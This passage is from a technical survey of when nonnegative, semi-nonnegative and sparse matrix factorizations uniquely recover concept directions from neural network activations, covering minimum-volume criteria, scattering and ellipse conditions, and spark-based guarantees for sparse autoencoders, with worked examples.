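| Positive and negative entries | 0.75 | 1.04 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |

*Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) maximises the volume of the codes H. When the fit is exact, this is equivalent to minimising the volume of the dictionary W, because the product of det(WᵀW) and det(HHᵀ) depends only on X. Since det(HHᵀ) is large when the rows of H are long and close to perpendicular, the criterion in effect favours concepts that seldom occur together, even if the true concepts often do.

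### Cutting the corners off a triangle

An example with three concepts shows where the guarantee stops holding. Let the codes be the six orderings of (1−t, t, 0), with t between 0 and ½. Each token contains a share 1−t of one concept, a share t of another, and none of the third. In the triangle picture, the codes span the full triangle at t = 0. As t grows, they span a hexagon, the triangle with its corners cut off.

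Each cut runs along the line where one concept's share is 1−t. The largest share of any concept on the inscribed circle is 2/3, so the hexagon contains the circle as long as 1−t is at least 2/3.

| t | Codes | Minimum-volume dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Separable, with a pure token for every concept | The true one |
| Between 0 and 1/3 | Sufficiently scattered, with no pure token | The true one |
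| 1/3 | The first condition holds and the second fails | A tie between the true dictionary and a wrong one |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | The first condition fails | A wrong one with a smaller volume |

At t = 1/3 the hexagon is regular, and the circle touches all six sides. Extending three alternate sides gives the true triangle, and extending the other three gives an upside-down triangle of the same size. For t > 1/3, the upside-down triangle is smaller, with sides 2 − 3t times as long as the true triangle's.

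At t = 0.4, for instance, the wrong triangle has 64% of the true triangle's area. Each wrong direction is 0.6 times the sum of two true directions, minus 0.2 times the third. A token with 60% of the first concept and 40% of the second appears to have 75% of one wrong concept and 25% of another. The wrong codes look cleaner than the true ones, and the fit is still exact.

Requiring a nonnegative dictionary excludes the wrong triangle if every concept has its own neuron, because the −0.2 then appears as a negative entry in W, but it may not otherwise. Laurberg and colleagues studied plain NMF with these same codes in both factors (W = Hᵀ). The factorization was unique when t was about 0.09 or 0.23, but not when it was 1/3 or 0.41. The case t ≈ 0.23 is their six-by-six matrix with a unique factorization and no zero entries.

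Lin and colleagues show that, with four or more concepts, the minimum-volume criterion succeeds if every ordered pair of concepts has a token made up of only those two, with more than half from the first. A split of 51% to 49% is enough. But this condition requires a token for each ordered pair, and the number of pairs rises from 12 with four concepts to 9,900 with a hundred.

### Uniqueness without the condition

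The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. If every concept has its own neuron, plain NMF is unique for every t below ½, even at values where the codes are not sufficiently scattered. Fu and colleagues note that the theorem for two scattered factors does not strictly include the older theorems based on separability.

Laurberg and colleagues give an example with even fewer zeros. They add the token (3,1,1), which contains all three concepts, to the earlier trio (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). No nonnegative combination of the trio produces the new token, so the trio no longer works as a dictionary, and the identity becomes the only possible one. Each concept is missing from just one token, whereas the scattered condition requires each to be missing from two.

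The minimum-volume criterion can also succeed without the condition. For example, four tokens with codes (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0.4,0,0.6) and (0,0.4,0.6) span a trapezoid that leaves out the top of the circle, because no token has more than 60% of the third concept. The smallest enclosing triangle is still the true one because the two pure tokens fix the other two corners, whereas the hexagon is missing all three.

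So a factorization that fails the check may still be unique. To show that it is ambiguous, we need a necessary condition for uniqueness, and Laurberg and colleagues prove one for plain NMF. For every ordered pair of concepts, some token must contain the first without the second. This is impossible for "labrador" and "dog", because any token that contains "labrador" also contains "dog". The same condition must hold with neurons, the rows of W, in place of tokens.

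Lin and colleagues prove that, with r ≥ 3 concepts and codes that sum to one for each token, the minimum-volume criterion can recover the correct concepts only if at least one token has a code vector longer than 1/√(r−1). This condition is far from sufficient. In the hexagon at t = 0.4, every token's code vector has length 0.72, above the threshold of 0.71, but the criterion still selects the wrong triangle.

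*Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness in a form of semi-NMF. The earlier scattering conditions compare the codes with a fixed shape, such as the ball, whatever the dictionary is. The new condition also depends on the dictionary.

### Why checking is hard

To check the condition, we can look for a possible row of the matrix A from the proof. The task is to

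maximize ‖x‖, subject to sum(x) = 1 and x·h ≥ 0 for every token's codes h.

The vectors (1,0,…,0), (0,1,…,0) and so on always satisfy the constraints and have length one. H is sufficiently scattered if every other vector that satisfies the constraints is shorter than one. In the hexagon at t = 0.4, the vector (−0.5, 0.75, 0.75) satisfies them and has length 1.17, so the first condition fails. Its dot products with the six codes are 0, 0.25 and 0.75, each occurring twice. These dot products are the amounts of one of the wrong concepts. At t = 1/3, the vector (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) has length exactly one, so only the second condition fails.

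The constraints define a region with flat sides, and the longest vector in it lies at a corner. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, and a search that moves from corner to corner as long as the length increases can stop at a local maximum. Maximizing a convex function such as length over such a region is NP-hard in general, and so is checking the condition. Finding the minimum-volume simplex is also NP-hard, although Lin and colleagues report that approximate algorithms often do well in practice.

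Part of the condition is much easier to test. The equal mixture of all concepts but one lies in C, so cone(H) must contain it. Linear programming can check this quickly for each concept. Codes must pass this test to be sufficiently scattered, but passing does not guarantee that they are. The hexagon passes for every t up to ½, since (1−t, t, 0) and (t, 1−t, 0) sum to (1,1,0).

Gillis and Luce published the first program that checks the full condition, with versions in MATLAB and Python. It runs the easy test first, then passes the maximization to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Gurobi repeatedly divides the search region into smaller pieces, computes an upper limit on vector length in each, and discards those that cannot contain a violation. The search stops as soon as it finds a vector longer than one, so the program often rejects badly scattered codes almost immediately.

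Checks on random codes with up to ten concepts took at most 6.3 seconds on average. With 20 concepts, 200 tokens and between 4 and 14 concepts per token, most checks reached the five-minute limit. A search that reaches the limit without finding a violation is still some evidence that the condition holds. The dictionaries that Shafran and colleagues fitted to language models have 100 to 400 concepts, so this method seems unlikely to confirm the condition exactly for them, although it might still find a violation.

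Gillis and Luce also factorized five satellite and aerial images with a minimum-volume method, using three to seven materials. The codes for three of the images passed the full check. One of the other two passed the easy test but failed the full check. No check took more than 15 seconds, even though the largest image had 160,000 pixels.

If the codes pass the check, the fitted factorization is the only minimum-volume solution for the fitted product WH, but it may not be the true factorization. In the hexagon at t = 0.4, for example, the codes under the wrong dictionary are the orderings of (0.75, 0.25, 0). These are sufficiently scattered, so they would pass.

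### How many zeros random codes need

Fu and colleagues tested how often random codes meet the condition. They generated codes for 500 samples, drawing the entries from an exponential distribution and setting randomly chosen entries to zero. They varied the number of concepts and the share of nonzero entries, and solved the maximization approximately. For each share of nonzero entries, the codes went abruptly from nearly always meeting the condition to nearly always failing it as the number of concepts changed.

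They add, citing Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami, that r − 1 zeros per concept are enough with very high probability for random codes like these. This is the minimum the condition allows, so the condition would be very easy to meet.

The figure is too optimistic if taken literally. Suppose there are three concepts and each is missing from exactly two tokens. With exponential entries, those two tokens fall at random points along one side of the triangle. The condition requires them to lie on opposite sides of its midpoint, which happens half the time. This must happen on all three sides, so the condition holds for at most about one matrix in eight.

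Gillis and Luce's exact checks also suggest that random codes need a few times r zeros per concept. With r = 20 concepts, 200 tokens and 16 concepts per token, each concept was missing from about 40 tokens, roughly twice r − 1, and all 20 random matrices failed the easy test. With 14 concepts per token, each concept was missing from about 60 tokens. Of the 20 matrices, 15 passed the easy test, and the exact check on those 15 then ran until the time limit. A few times r is still small compared with the many thousands of tokens a researcher may have.

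Lin and colleagues varied the purity of the pixels instead. They mixed real spectra from a US Geological Survey library into 1,000 artificial pixels and discarded any code vector longer than a chosen limit. The minimum-volume method recovered the spectra perfectly when the limit was above 1/√(r−1) and made errors otherwise, as their theorems predict.

All of these simulations place the zeros independently of what the concepts mean. Real concepts tend to appear and disappear together, so H can have many zeros and still leave parts of a face empty. If every token without "baseball" also lacks "inning", adding more such tokens will not fill the empty part of that face.

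### Noise and small nonzero codes

The theorems assume an exact fit. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, extend the minimum-volume result to noisy data by replacing C with a larger cone, the set of all nonnegative x with

sum(x) ≥ p · ‖x‖, where p lies between 1 and √(r−1).

At p = 1 the cone is the whole nonnegative region, so codes whose cone contains it must be separable. At p = √(r−1) the cone is C. With three or more concepts, codes are sufficiently scattered exactly when their cone contains one of the cones with p below √(r−1), all of which are larger than C.

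Let ε be the largest error in any token's activation vector. If ε is below a certain threshold, the error in the recovered dictionary is at most proportional to √ε. For exactly separable codes, it is at most proportional to ε. The threshold is lower when there are more concepts or when their directions are close to linearly dependent, and it falls to zero as p approaches √(r−1). In the hexagon, the threshold is about 140 times lower at t = 0.3 than at t = 0, although both sets of codes are sufficiently scattered. These are worst-case guarantees, so a method may tolerate more noise than the threshold allows. But at any nonzero noise level, there are sufficiently scattered codes for which the minimum-volume solution is far from the true dictionary.

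Codes that are nearly zero cause a related problem. Laurberg and colleagues built both factors from the orderings of (1, 0.3, 0), which gives a unique factorization, and then added the same small amount to every entry. This removed all the zeros, so the factorization was no longer unique. When the amount was 0.01 or 0.05, every alternative dictionary was still close to the true one, but at 0.15 the alternatives could differ widely from it.

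The number of zeros in a fitted H does not show which case applies to a language model, because algorithms that require nonnegative codes set many small codes to exactly zero, even if the concept was weakly present in the token.

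## Signed activations and semi-nonnegative factorization

Plain NMF requires activations with no negative entries. Many image networks met this requirement because they used ReLU, and *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) applied NMF directly to their activations. Most current language models have both positive and negative activations.

### Which activations are nonnegative

| Activations | Possible values | Examples |
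|---|---|---|
| ReLU and squared ReLU neurons | Zero or positive | OPT, Nemotron 3 Nano |
| GELU neurons | No lower than −0.17 | GPT-2 |
| Gated neurons with SiLU (SwiGLU) | Either sign, any size | Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen |
| Gated neurons with GELU (GeGLU) | Either sign, any size | Gemma |
| Residual stream | Either sign, any size | All transformers |

GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to ReLU whose outputs can fall slightly below zero. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gives their minimum values as −0.170 and −0.278.

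A gated neuron's activation is φ(g·h)(u·h), where h is the rescaled residual stream vector, g and u are weight vectors, and φ is SiLU or GELU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the activation is strongly negative when g·h is large and u·h is strongly negative, and that reversing the signs of both u and the neuron's output weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron is therefore a convention, and the results of a method that discarded negative activations would depend on it.

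Even the small negative values of SiLU and GELU affect the computation. In many gated models, adjacent layers write partly opposite vectors into the residual stream. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the negative values of φ to zero in one MLP, most or all of this opposition disappeared. The cosine between the two layers' outputs rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in one test and from −0.22 to 0.03 in another.

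Some recent models do have nonnegative neurons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an open NVIDIA model that uses squared ReLU. *Training nGPT* (2026) used the same function to make its results comparable with that model family, but found that SwiGLU had a net advantage of 15–20%, which grew with the compute budget. It recommends SwiGLU for future nGPT models.

### Forcing the signs

One way to apply NMF to signed activations is to add a constant that makes every entry nonnegative. Suppose two GELU neurons give three tokens the activations (1,0), (0,1) and (−0.17,−0.17). These tokens surround the origin, so no two directions could produce all three with nonnegative codes. Adding 0.17 to every entry turns them into (1.17,0.17), (0.17,1.17) and (0,0). Two concepts now fit exactly, but the dictionary is not unique, since both the identity matrix and the first two shifted vectors work. The third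 token now appears to contain no concepts, while a token whose neurons were both at zero would appear to contain some of each.

*Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values* (2023) handles the shift more carefully by adding the same fixed constant to the reconstruction as to the data. The reconstruction of the original data is still a product of two nonnegative factors, so it cannot reproduce negative entries. This suits measurements that are negative only because of noise, but not language model activations, whose negative values are part of the signal.

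Another way to make signed activations nonnegative is to record the positive and negative parts of each neuron in separate rows, so that (2,−1) becomes (2,0,0,1). After this split, concepts can no longer cancel each other. Suppose the true directions are (1,1) and (1,−1), and a token contains one unit of each. Its activations are (2,0), which become (2,0,0,0) after splitting. The split directions are (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,1), which add up to (2,1,0,1), so the true concepts no longer fit the token. As a result, data generated by two concepts can need three to fit it.

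*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) rejects plain NMF because its transformers use GELU, which can output negative values. It uses convex NMF instead, which accepts negative data but requires each column of one factor to be a weighted average of the data columns. If those columns are token activations, each concept direction is a weighted average of them, so the cone generated by the concept directions lies inside the cone generated by the data. When the directions are linearly independent, an exact fit therefore requires every concept to have a pure token, one whose activation contains only that concept, so the method in effect assumes separability.

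### What semi-NMF loses

Semi-NMF avoids these distortions by allowing negative entries in the dictionary. The dictionary's cone must still contain the data, but it no longer has to stay inside the nonnegative region.

Take the four tokens (1,0), (0,1), (2,1) and (1,2), for which the identity is the only NMF dictionary. The dictionary with columns (5,−1) and (−1,5) also fits them:

| Token | Codes with the identity | Codes with (5,−1) and (−1,5) |
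|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 and 0 | 5/24 and 1/24 |
| (0,1) | 0 and 1 | 1/24 and 5/24 |
| (2,1) | 2 and 1 | 11/24 and 7/24 |
| (1,2) | 1 and 2 | 7/24 and 11/24 |

All the new codes are positive, so the pure tokens have become mixtures. We could widen the wedge further, up to a half-plane, and the data would still fit.

Plain NMF allows a change of dictionary only if both WQ and Q⁻¹H are nonnegative, but semi-NMF does not require WQ to be nonnegative. We can therefore choose any invertible matrix with nonnegative entries as Q⁻¹, and the new codes Q⁻¹H are nonnegative because H is. Exact semi-NMF with two or more concepts is thus never unique without a further criterion, whatever the data, even if every concept has a pure token.

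Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, show that the remaining constraint, nonnegative codes, is weak: any matrix of rank k has an exact semi-NMF with at most k + 1 concepts. Their construction starts with any k directions that reproduce the data using codes of either sign, then adds one more direction equal to minus their sum. The k + 1 directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all of a token's codes leaves its reconstruction unchanged. We can therefore raise each token's codes until none is negative. When k = 2, the data lie in a plane, and the construction corresponds to enclosing them in a large enough triangle.

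If all the nonzero data points lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, k concepts are enough. Nonnegative data always meet this condition. For such data, Gillis and Kumar find that a simple transformation of the singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA, almost always gives an optimal semi-NMF. They question whether semi-NMF of nonnegative data makes sense without more structure, such as sparse codes. Their transformation usually leaves only one zero in each row of the codes, so nearly every concept would appear in nearly every token.

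A best fit may also not exist. For the tokens (1,0), (−1,0) and (0,1), the directions (1,δ) and (−1,δ) fit better and better as δ shrinks towards zero, but no pair of directions fits exactly. The third token's two codes both equal 1/(2δ), so they grow without limit as δ shrinks.

In practice, the result also varies with the algorithm's starting point. In Gillis and Kumar's tests on artificial data with 80 concepts, runs from random starting points had an average error 5.5% above that of the best unconstrained fit after 100 rounds of updates.

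### A criterion has to choose

The minimum-volume criterion chooses the dictionary whose columns enclose the smallest volume, and sparsity penalties favour codes with few or small entries. Shafran and colleagues instead make the dictionary sparse by keeping only the largest entries in each column. Nonnegative data can also need such a rule. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) points out that nonnegative dictionaries are often too dense for the theorem that requires both factors to be sufficiently scattered.

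Least energy is another possible rule. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington study a network that reconstructs its input while keeping its activity and weights small. The motivation comes from neuroscience, since neurons cannot fire at negative rates and firing costs energy. For an activation vector x, the network computes

z = Mx + b and x = Uz + c, with every entry of z nonnegative.

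Here z holds the activities of the network's own neurons, M and U are weight matrices, and b and c are constant vectors. Training minimizes

mean of ‖z‖² + λ(‖M‖² + ‖U‖²),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M, and λ sets the cost of weights relative to activity. The data come from a true dictionary W and true codes h, so x = Wh. The codes may have either sign.

Recovery means that each neuron depends on only one concept and every concept has at least one neuron. The neuron's activity is then proportional to the concept's amount minus its lowest amount in the data. If a concept is usually near its highest amount, a neuron that tracks its absence is less active on average than one that tracks its presence.

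This criterion can give a different answer from the others. For the four tokens above, minimum volume selects the identity, because each concept has a pure token. In the least-energy network, one neuron tracks the total of the two amounts and another tracks their difference, so the network does not recover these concepts.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, explain why through the constants in b. Subtract each concept's mean, and suppose the concepts are uncorrelated and have perpendicular directions. A neuron needs a constant just large enough to keep its activity from going negative. If separate neurons need constants b₁ and b₂, a neuron for the sum of the two concepts uses less energy when its own constant b satisfies

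b² < b₁² + b₂².

If both concepts are at their lowest in the same token, b equals b₁ + b₂ and separate neurons use less energy. In the four tokens, each amount has a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, but the two amounts are never both 0 in the same token. Their sum never falls more than 1 below its mean, so b, b₁ and b₂ are all 1, and mixing the concepts uses less energy. Adding the tokens (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2) makes separate neurons optimal.

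### The ellipse condition

The 2024 paper gives an exact condition for perpendicular concept directions, and *Convex Efficient Coding* extends it to directions at any angle. Its theorem is the first condition for a form of semi-NMF that is both necessary and sufficient. Subtract the mean from each concept's codes, and define:

- G = WᵀW, the dot products between concept directions;
- Σ, the covariance matrix of the codes;
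- mⱼ, the lowest centred amount of concept j, after reversing the concept's sign if necessary so that its highest amount is at least as far from zero;
- D, a diagonal matrix with Dⱼⱼ² = (Σⱼⱼ + mⱼ² + λ(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) / (λGⱼⱼ).

These give the matrix

F = λDGD − λG⁻¹ − Σ.

When F is positive definite, the points x with xᵀF⁻¹x = 1 form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid with more concepts. The network recovers the concepts if and only if two conditions hold:

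1. The convex hull of the centred codes, the smallest convex shape that contains them, encloses the ellipse.
2. The hull and the ellipse touch only where a single concept is at an extreme.

The diagonal entries of F are mⱼ², so the ellipse extends exactly as far as each concept's lowest amount. The off-diagonal entries determine its tilt. When the directions are perpendicular, these entries are the negatives of the covariances, and λ has no effect. For the four tokens, F is the identity matrix and the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The centred codes are (0,−1), (−1,0), (1,0) and (0,1), which form a diamond inside the circle. The four added tokens extend the diamond to a square that encloses the circle.

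The proof in *Convex Efficient Coding* compares separate neurons with every possible mixture.

1. Find the best network with one neuron per concept. Stronger responses cost more activity and input weight but allow smaller output weights, so each concept has a best response strength. This balance produces the matrix D.
2. Add a weak neuron that responds to a mixture of concepts with weights w. To leading order, the energy changes in proportion to (min w·h)² − wᵀFw, where the minimum is over the centred codes. If this is negative for any w, mixing saves energy. The hull encloses the ellipse exactly when it is never negative.
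3. Rewrite the problem in terms of the dot products between tokens' neuron activities. With enough neurons the problem is convex in these dot products, so a solution that no small change improves is the best overall.
4. Any other best solution must be a rotation or reflection of the first. The second condition leaves only solutions with separate neurons.

The convexity argument requires more neurons than tokens, but the result also holds for smaller networks. The solution with separate neurons needs only one neuron per concept, and one spare neuron is enough to lower the energy when the condition fails.

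### How alignment warps the ellipse

If two concept directions point partly the same way, a neuron can read the sum of the concepts with smaller weights. This makes mixtures of the same sign cheaper. For two concepts with directions of length one and cosine ρ, and with the same variance v and lowest centred amount m, the off-diagonal entry of F is

ρ(v + m² + 2λ/(1−ρ²)) − c,

where c is the covariance between the concepts. A positive ρ stretches the ellipse towards tokens with a lot of both concepts, and a negative ρ stretches it towards tokens with a lot of one and little of the other.

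The next table applies the condition with λ = 0.1 to concepts that are either present (1) or absent (0). Within each row, the listed combinations occur equally often.

| Combinations in the data | Cosine between directions | Least-energy network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, first only, second only, both | 0 | Recovers the concepts |
| Neither, first only, second only, both | 0.5 | Mixes them |
| Neither, first only, second only | 0 | Mixes them |
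| Neither, first only, second only | −0.35 | Recovers them |

In the second row, F is no longer positive definite, and the stretched curve does not close, so the codes cannot enclose it. For these data, this change occurs at a cosine of about 0.34. In the third row, the network can save energy with a neuron that is active when both concepts are absent. If the directions point partly away from each other, that neuron uses enough additional energy to restore recovery. The minimum-volume criterion recovers the concepts in all four rows, since each has a pure token.

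*Convex Efficient Coding* tests the theory with numerical solutions for two artificial datasets, and both results match the predictions. For the first dataset, the network separated the concepts when their directions were perpendicular but mixed them when the directions pointed partly away from each other. For the second, it mixed concepts with perpendicular directions but separated them when the directions were partly aligned.

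Dorrell and colleagues earlier tested the perpendicular case. Removing a single data point from one dataset changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones, as the ellipse predicted. Across many generated datasets, the condition correctly predicted when the neurons would separate, but a measure of statistical dependence between the concepts did not.

They also trained nonlinear ReLU networks on images with one lit pixel to report which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. When these two variables were independent, networks trained with penalties on activity and weights represented them in separate hidden neurons. Without the penalties, the variables did not separate. Leaving out corner combinations, such as the lowest value of both variables, made neurons mix the variables much more than leaving out combinations along the diagonal did. The theorem does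 not cover these networks, so the experiment supports the general pattern but not the exact ellipse.

### Comparison with the sufficiently scattered condition

Both conditions require the codes to reach far enough in every direction. One sets the required reach with a round cone that is the same for all data, and the other with an ellipse that depends on the dictionary, the covariances and the lowest amount of each concept.

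Repeating a token does not change the cone of the codes, so it cannot affect whether they are sufficiently scattered. But it changes the means and covariances, which can change what the least-energy network finds. A researcher could therefore get different concepts from the same kinds of text by sampling them in different proportions.

Neither condition implies the other. The third row of the table has pure tokens for both concepts, but the least-energy network mixes the concepts. The codes (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) contain no zeros, so they are not sufficiently scattered, and minimizing volume gives the directions of the tokens (2,1) and (1,2) instead of the concept directions. The centred codes form a square, so the least-energy network separates the concepts when their directions are perpendicular. It recovers only how the amounts of the concepts vary, because the constants absorb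 the one unit of each concept that every token contains.

Hierarchical concepts are also a problem for this criterion. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions, and "dog" is present in at most half the tokens. No token contains "labrador" without "dog", and the energy calculation shows that a neuron for dogs other than labradors always lowers the energy. The network therefore mixes the two concepts, however rare labradors are.

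*Convex Efficient Coding* also uses ellipses to study when all optimal nonnegative representations contain the same neurons, up to reordering. If the convex hull of the activities encloses an ellipse from a suitable family, every rotation or reflection other than a reordering makes some activity negative. This condition is looser than one based on the round cone because any ellipse in the family is enough.

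### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to the best possible solution, which training may not find. Convexity does not provide a fast algorithm, because even checking whether a table of dot products could come from nonnegative activities is NP-hard.

The basic theorem also requires exact reconstruction. An extension allows errors and penalizes their squares, and its ellipse depends on how heavily training penalizes activity and weights. In a simulation, the same data gave separate neurons under weak penalties and mixed neurons under stronger ones. Changing the penalties can therefore change which concepts appear.

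The theorem does not guarantee that a standard SAE will recover a model's concepts, even if the codes meet the ellipse condition. Unlike an SAE, the network in the theorem has no nonlinear step, and it penalizes squared activities and weights.

The most restrictive assumption for language models is that there are fewer concepts than dimensions and that the concepts' directions are linearly independent. The proof also works when the number of concepts equals the number of dimensions, but it doesn't cover superposition, where there are more concepts than dimensions. In that case the directions cannot be linearly independent, so G has no inverse and the matrix F does not exist.

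## Sparsity when concepts outnumber dimensions

Most of the uniqueness theorems so far require r to equal the rank of X, which cannot exceed d, so they do not apply under superposition. The codes then become ambiguous as well as the dictionary. W has more columns than dimensions, so its columns are linearly dependent and some nonzero vector v satisfies Wv = 0. Adding a multiple of v to a token's codes changes the codes but not the activations. If every concept is present in the token, small multiples of v leave all the codes positive, so the token has infinitely many valid codes even when W is known exactly.

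If every concept has a pure token (separability) and no direction is a nonnegative combination of the others, linear programming can still find the dictionary, but tokens that mix concepts can have several codes. Making those codes unique requires the further assumption that only a few concepts are active in any one token.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2k, no activation vector has two different codes with at most k active entries. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give the standard proof, which takes two lines:

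1. If Wh = Wh′, then W(h − h′) = 0, and h − h′ has at most 2k nonzero entries.
2. Any 2k columns of W are linearly independent, so h − h′ = 0.

Take three concepts in the plane, with directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2. Any two of these are independent and all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the result covers only k = 1. Tokens with one active concept lie on three separate lines, and the line identifies the concept. With two active concepts, the same activations can have more than one code:

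| Token | Code without the third concept | Code with the third concept |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1, 1, 0 (sum 2) | 0, 0, √2 (sum 1.41) |
| (2,1) | 2, 1, 0 (sum 3) | 1, 0, √2 (sum 2.41) |

The activation (1,1) could represent either two concepts or one. Requiring nonnegative codes does not settle which, since all four codes are nonnegative. A standard SAE penalizes the sum of the codes, so it favours the right-hand column regardless of which concepts the model used.

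Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1, and k can be at most d/2. Randomly drawn directions reach this limit with probability one. But if just three directions in a large dictionary lie in a plane, as they do when one concept's direction is the sum of two others, the spark is at most 3 and the guarantee fails for k above 1.

Squires and Ravikumar suggest training an SAE and then checking the spark of its dictionary. Computing the spark is NP-hard, but some lower bounds are easy to compute. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. This bound guarantees unique codes for up to five active concepts when μ = 0.1, but for only one when μ = 0.5.

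The bound gives only a weak guarantee for a wide dictionary. When a layer has 4,096 dimensions and the dictionary has eight times as many columns, the Welch bound implies that μ is at least about 0.015. Even if the columns were spread as evenly as possible, the guarantee would cover at most 34 active concepts. The true spark may be far higher than the bound from μ, but no efficient method can confirm this in general.

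A large spark also gives no protection against noise. Two directions one degree apart are linearly independent, yet an error of less than 2% of a token's length can turn one concept into the other. The restricted isometry property is a stronger condition that deals with this. It requires

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every h with at most 2k nonzero entries and some δ below 1. If two codes with k active entries then produce activations a distance ε apart, the codes themselves are at most ε/√(1 − δ) apart. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relaxes the property to a form that researchers can measure, because a dictionary can be stable across training runs while the codes remain ambiguous.

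### Learning the dictionary too

In practice the researcher doesn't know W, and a large spark alone is not enough to recover it. The data must also contain varied combinations of concepts.

Squires and Ravikumar show that the dictionary is unique if its spark exceeds 2k and every combination of k concepts occurs, in amounts that vary freely. The tokens that contain a given set of k concepts then fill a k-dimensional subspace, and any other dictionary that fits the data must produce the same subspaces. For example, when k = 2, tokens about baseball and politics fill one plane, and tokens about baseball and money fill another. The two planes meet only along the direction for baseball, so the other dictionary must also contain that direction.

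If baseball occurred only together with politics, there would be no second plane to fix its direction. Hierarchical concepts such as "dog" and "labrador" always have this problem, because a labrador is always a dog. We can add some of the "dog" direction to the "labrador" direction and reduce the amount of "dog" in every token where "labrador" is active. The fit is still exact, and no token has more active concepts than before.

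The theorem compares the dictionary only with other dictionaries whose spark also exceeds 2k. Standard SAE training does not impose this condition, so a trained dictionary that meets it is unique only among dictionaries that also meet it. The theorem also assumes unlimited data.

Uniqueness results for a finite number of tokens require very large samples. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, review two of them. The first, by Aharon and colleagues, needs at least k + 1 tokens for every combination of k concepts, where k is the number of concepts per token. With 100 concepts and three per token, there are 161,700 combinations, so at least 646,800 tokens are needed. The result also requires that no other k-dimensional subspace contain k + 1 tokens, which Cohen and Gillis consider close to assuming uniqueness from the start. The second, by Hillar and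 Sommer, drops that requirement but needs many more tokens for each combination, about 78 billion in total for the same example.

An SAE with 16,384 columns and 50 active entries per token has about 10¹⁴⁶ possible combinations of active entries, so no corpus could contain them all. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they allow for the worst possible placement of the tokens, so they leave open whether real text has enough variety to determine a dictionary of this size.

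### Dictionaries no wider than the space

Cohen and Gillis obtain much smaller numbers when the concept directions are linearly independent, a condition that rules out superposition. Their theorem uses sparsity alone, so the entries of the codes can be positive or negative.

The tokens that lack a given concept lie on the hyperplane spanned by the other r − 1 directions. Each direction is the line where r − 1 of these hyperplanes meet, so finding the hyperplanes is equivalent to finding the dictionary. If every token has at most k active concepts, the dictionary is unique when each hyperplane contains at least

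⌊r(r − 2)/(r − k)⌋ + 1

tokens, any r − 1 of which are linearly independent. (The brackets mean rounding down.)

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a rival dictionary fits the data but lacks one of these hyperplanes. Each of the rival's r hyperplanes can contain at most r − 2 of the tokens on the original hyperplane, because sharing r − 1 independent tokens would make the two hyperplanes equal. Every token lacks at least r − k of the rival's concepts, so it lies on at least r − k of the rival's hyperplanes. The original hyperplane therefore contains at most r(r − 2)/(r − k) tokens, which is fewer than the theorem requires.

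With three concepts and at most two per token, the theorem requires four tokens on each plane. Cohen and Gillis give an example where three are not enough, in which nine tokens, three on each plane, fit two different dictionaries. The example refutes an earlier theorem by Georgiev and colleagues, but randomly placed tokens would almost never line up this way. Nine tokens can be enough if they are distributed unevenly, with four on one plane, three new ones on the second and two new ones on the third. Once the first plane is known, the others take fewer tokens to determine.

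This criterion can succeed where minimizing volume fails, as in the hexagon from the discussion of minimum volume. The codes of its six tokens are the orderings of (0.6, 0.4, 0), with two tokens on each side of the true triangle, and minimizing volume gives the upside-down triangle. Adding tokens whose codes are the orderings of (0.55, 0.45, 0) does not change the outline of the data, so minimizing volume still gives the wrong answer. But each side of the true triangle now has four tokens, so only the true dictionary leaves at least one concept out of every token. Under the upside-down triangle, the new tokens contain all three concepts.

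When the share of concepts missing from each token is fixed, the number of tokens the theorem requires grows only in proportion to r, the number of concepts. With 100 concepts and 10 missing from each token, every concept must be missing from at least 981 suitable tokens. Each token counts towards the 10 concepts it lacks, so the smallest possible total is 9,810 tokens.

The theorem is less useful for very sparse codes, which are the usual case in interpretability. With 100 concepts and three per token, it requires 102 tokens on each hyperplane, any 99 of them independent. Each of the other 99 concepts would then have to appear in at least four of those tokens, for a total of at least 396 appearances, but 102 tokens with three concepts each allow only 306. Adding more tokens makes the shortfall larger, so no data can meet the condition.

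Results that assume random codes cover this case better. *Local Identifiability of l₁-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) studies square dictionaries and a criterion that minimizes the sum of the codes' absolute values. It shows that the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability when the number of samples is roughly proportional to r log r. There can be up to about 1/μ² active concepts, where μ is again the largest cosine. This guarantee is weaker than uniqueness, since a dictionary far from the true one might give a lower sum.

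### What an autoencoder recovers

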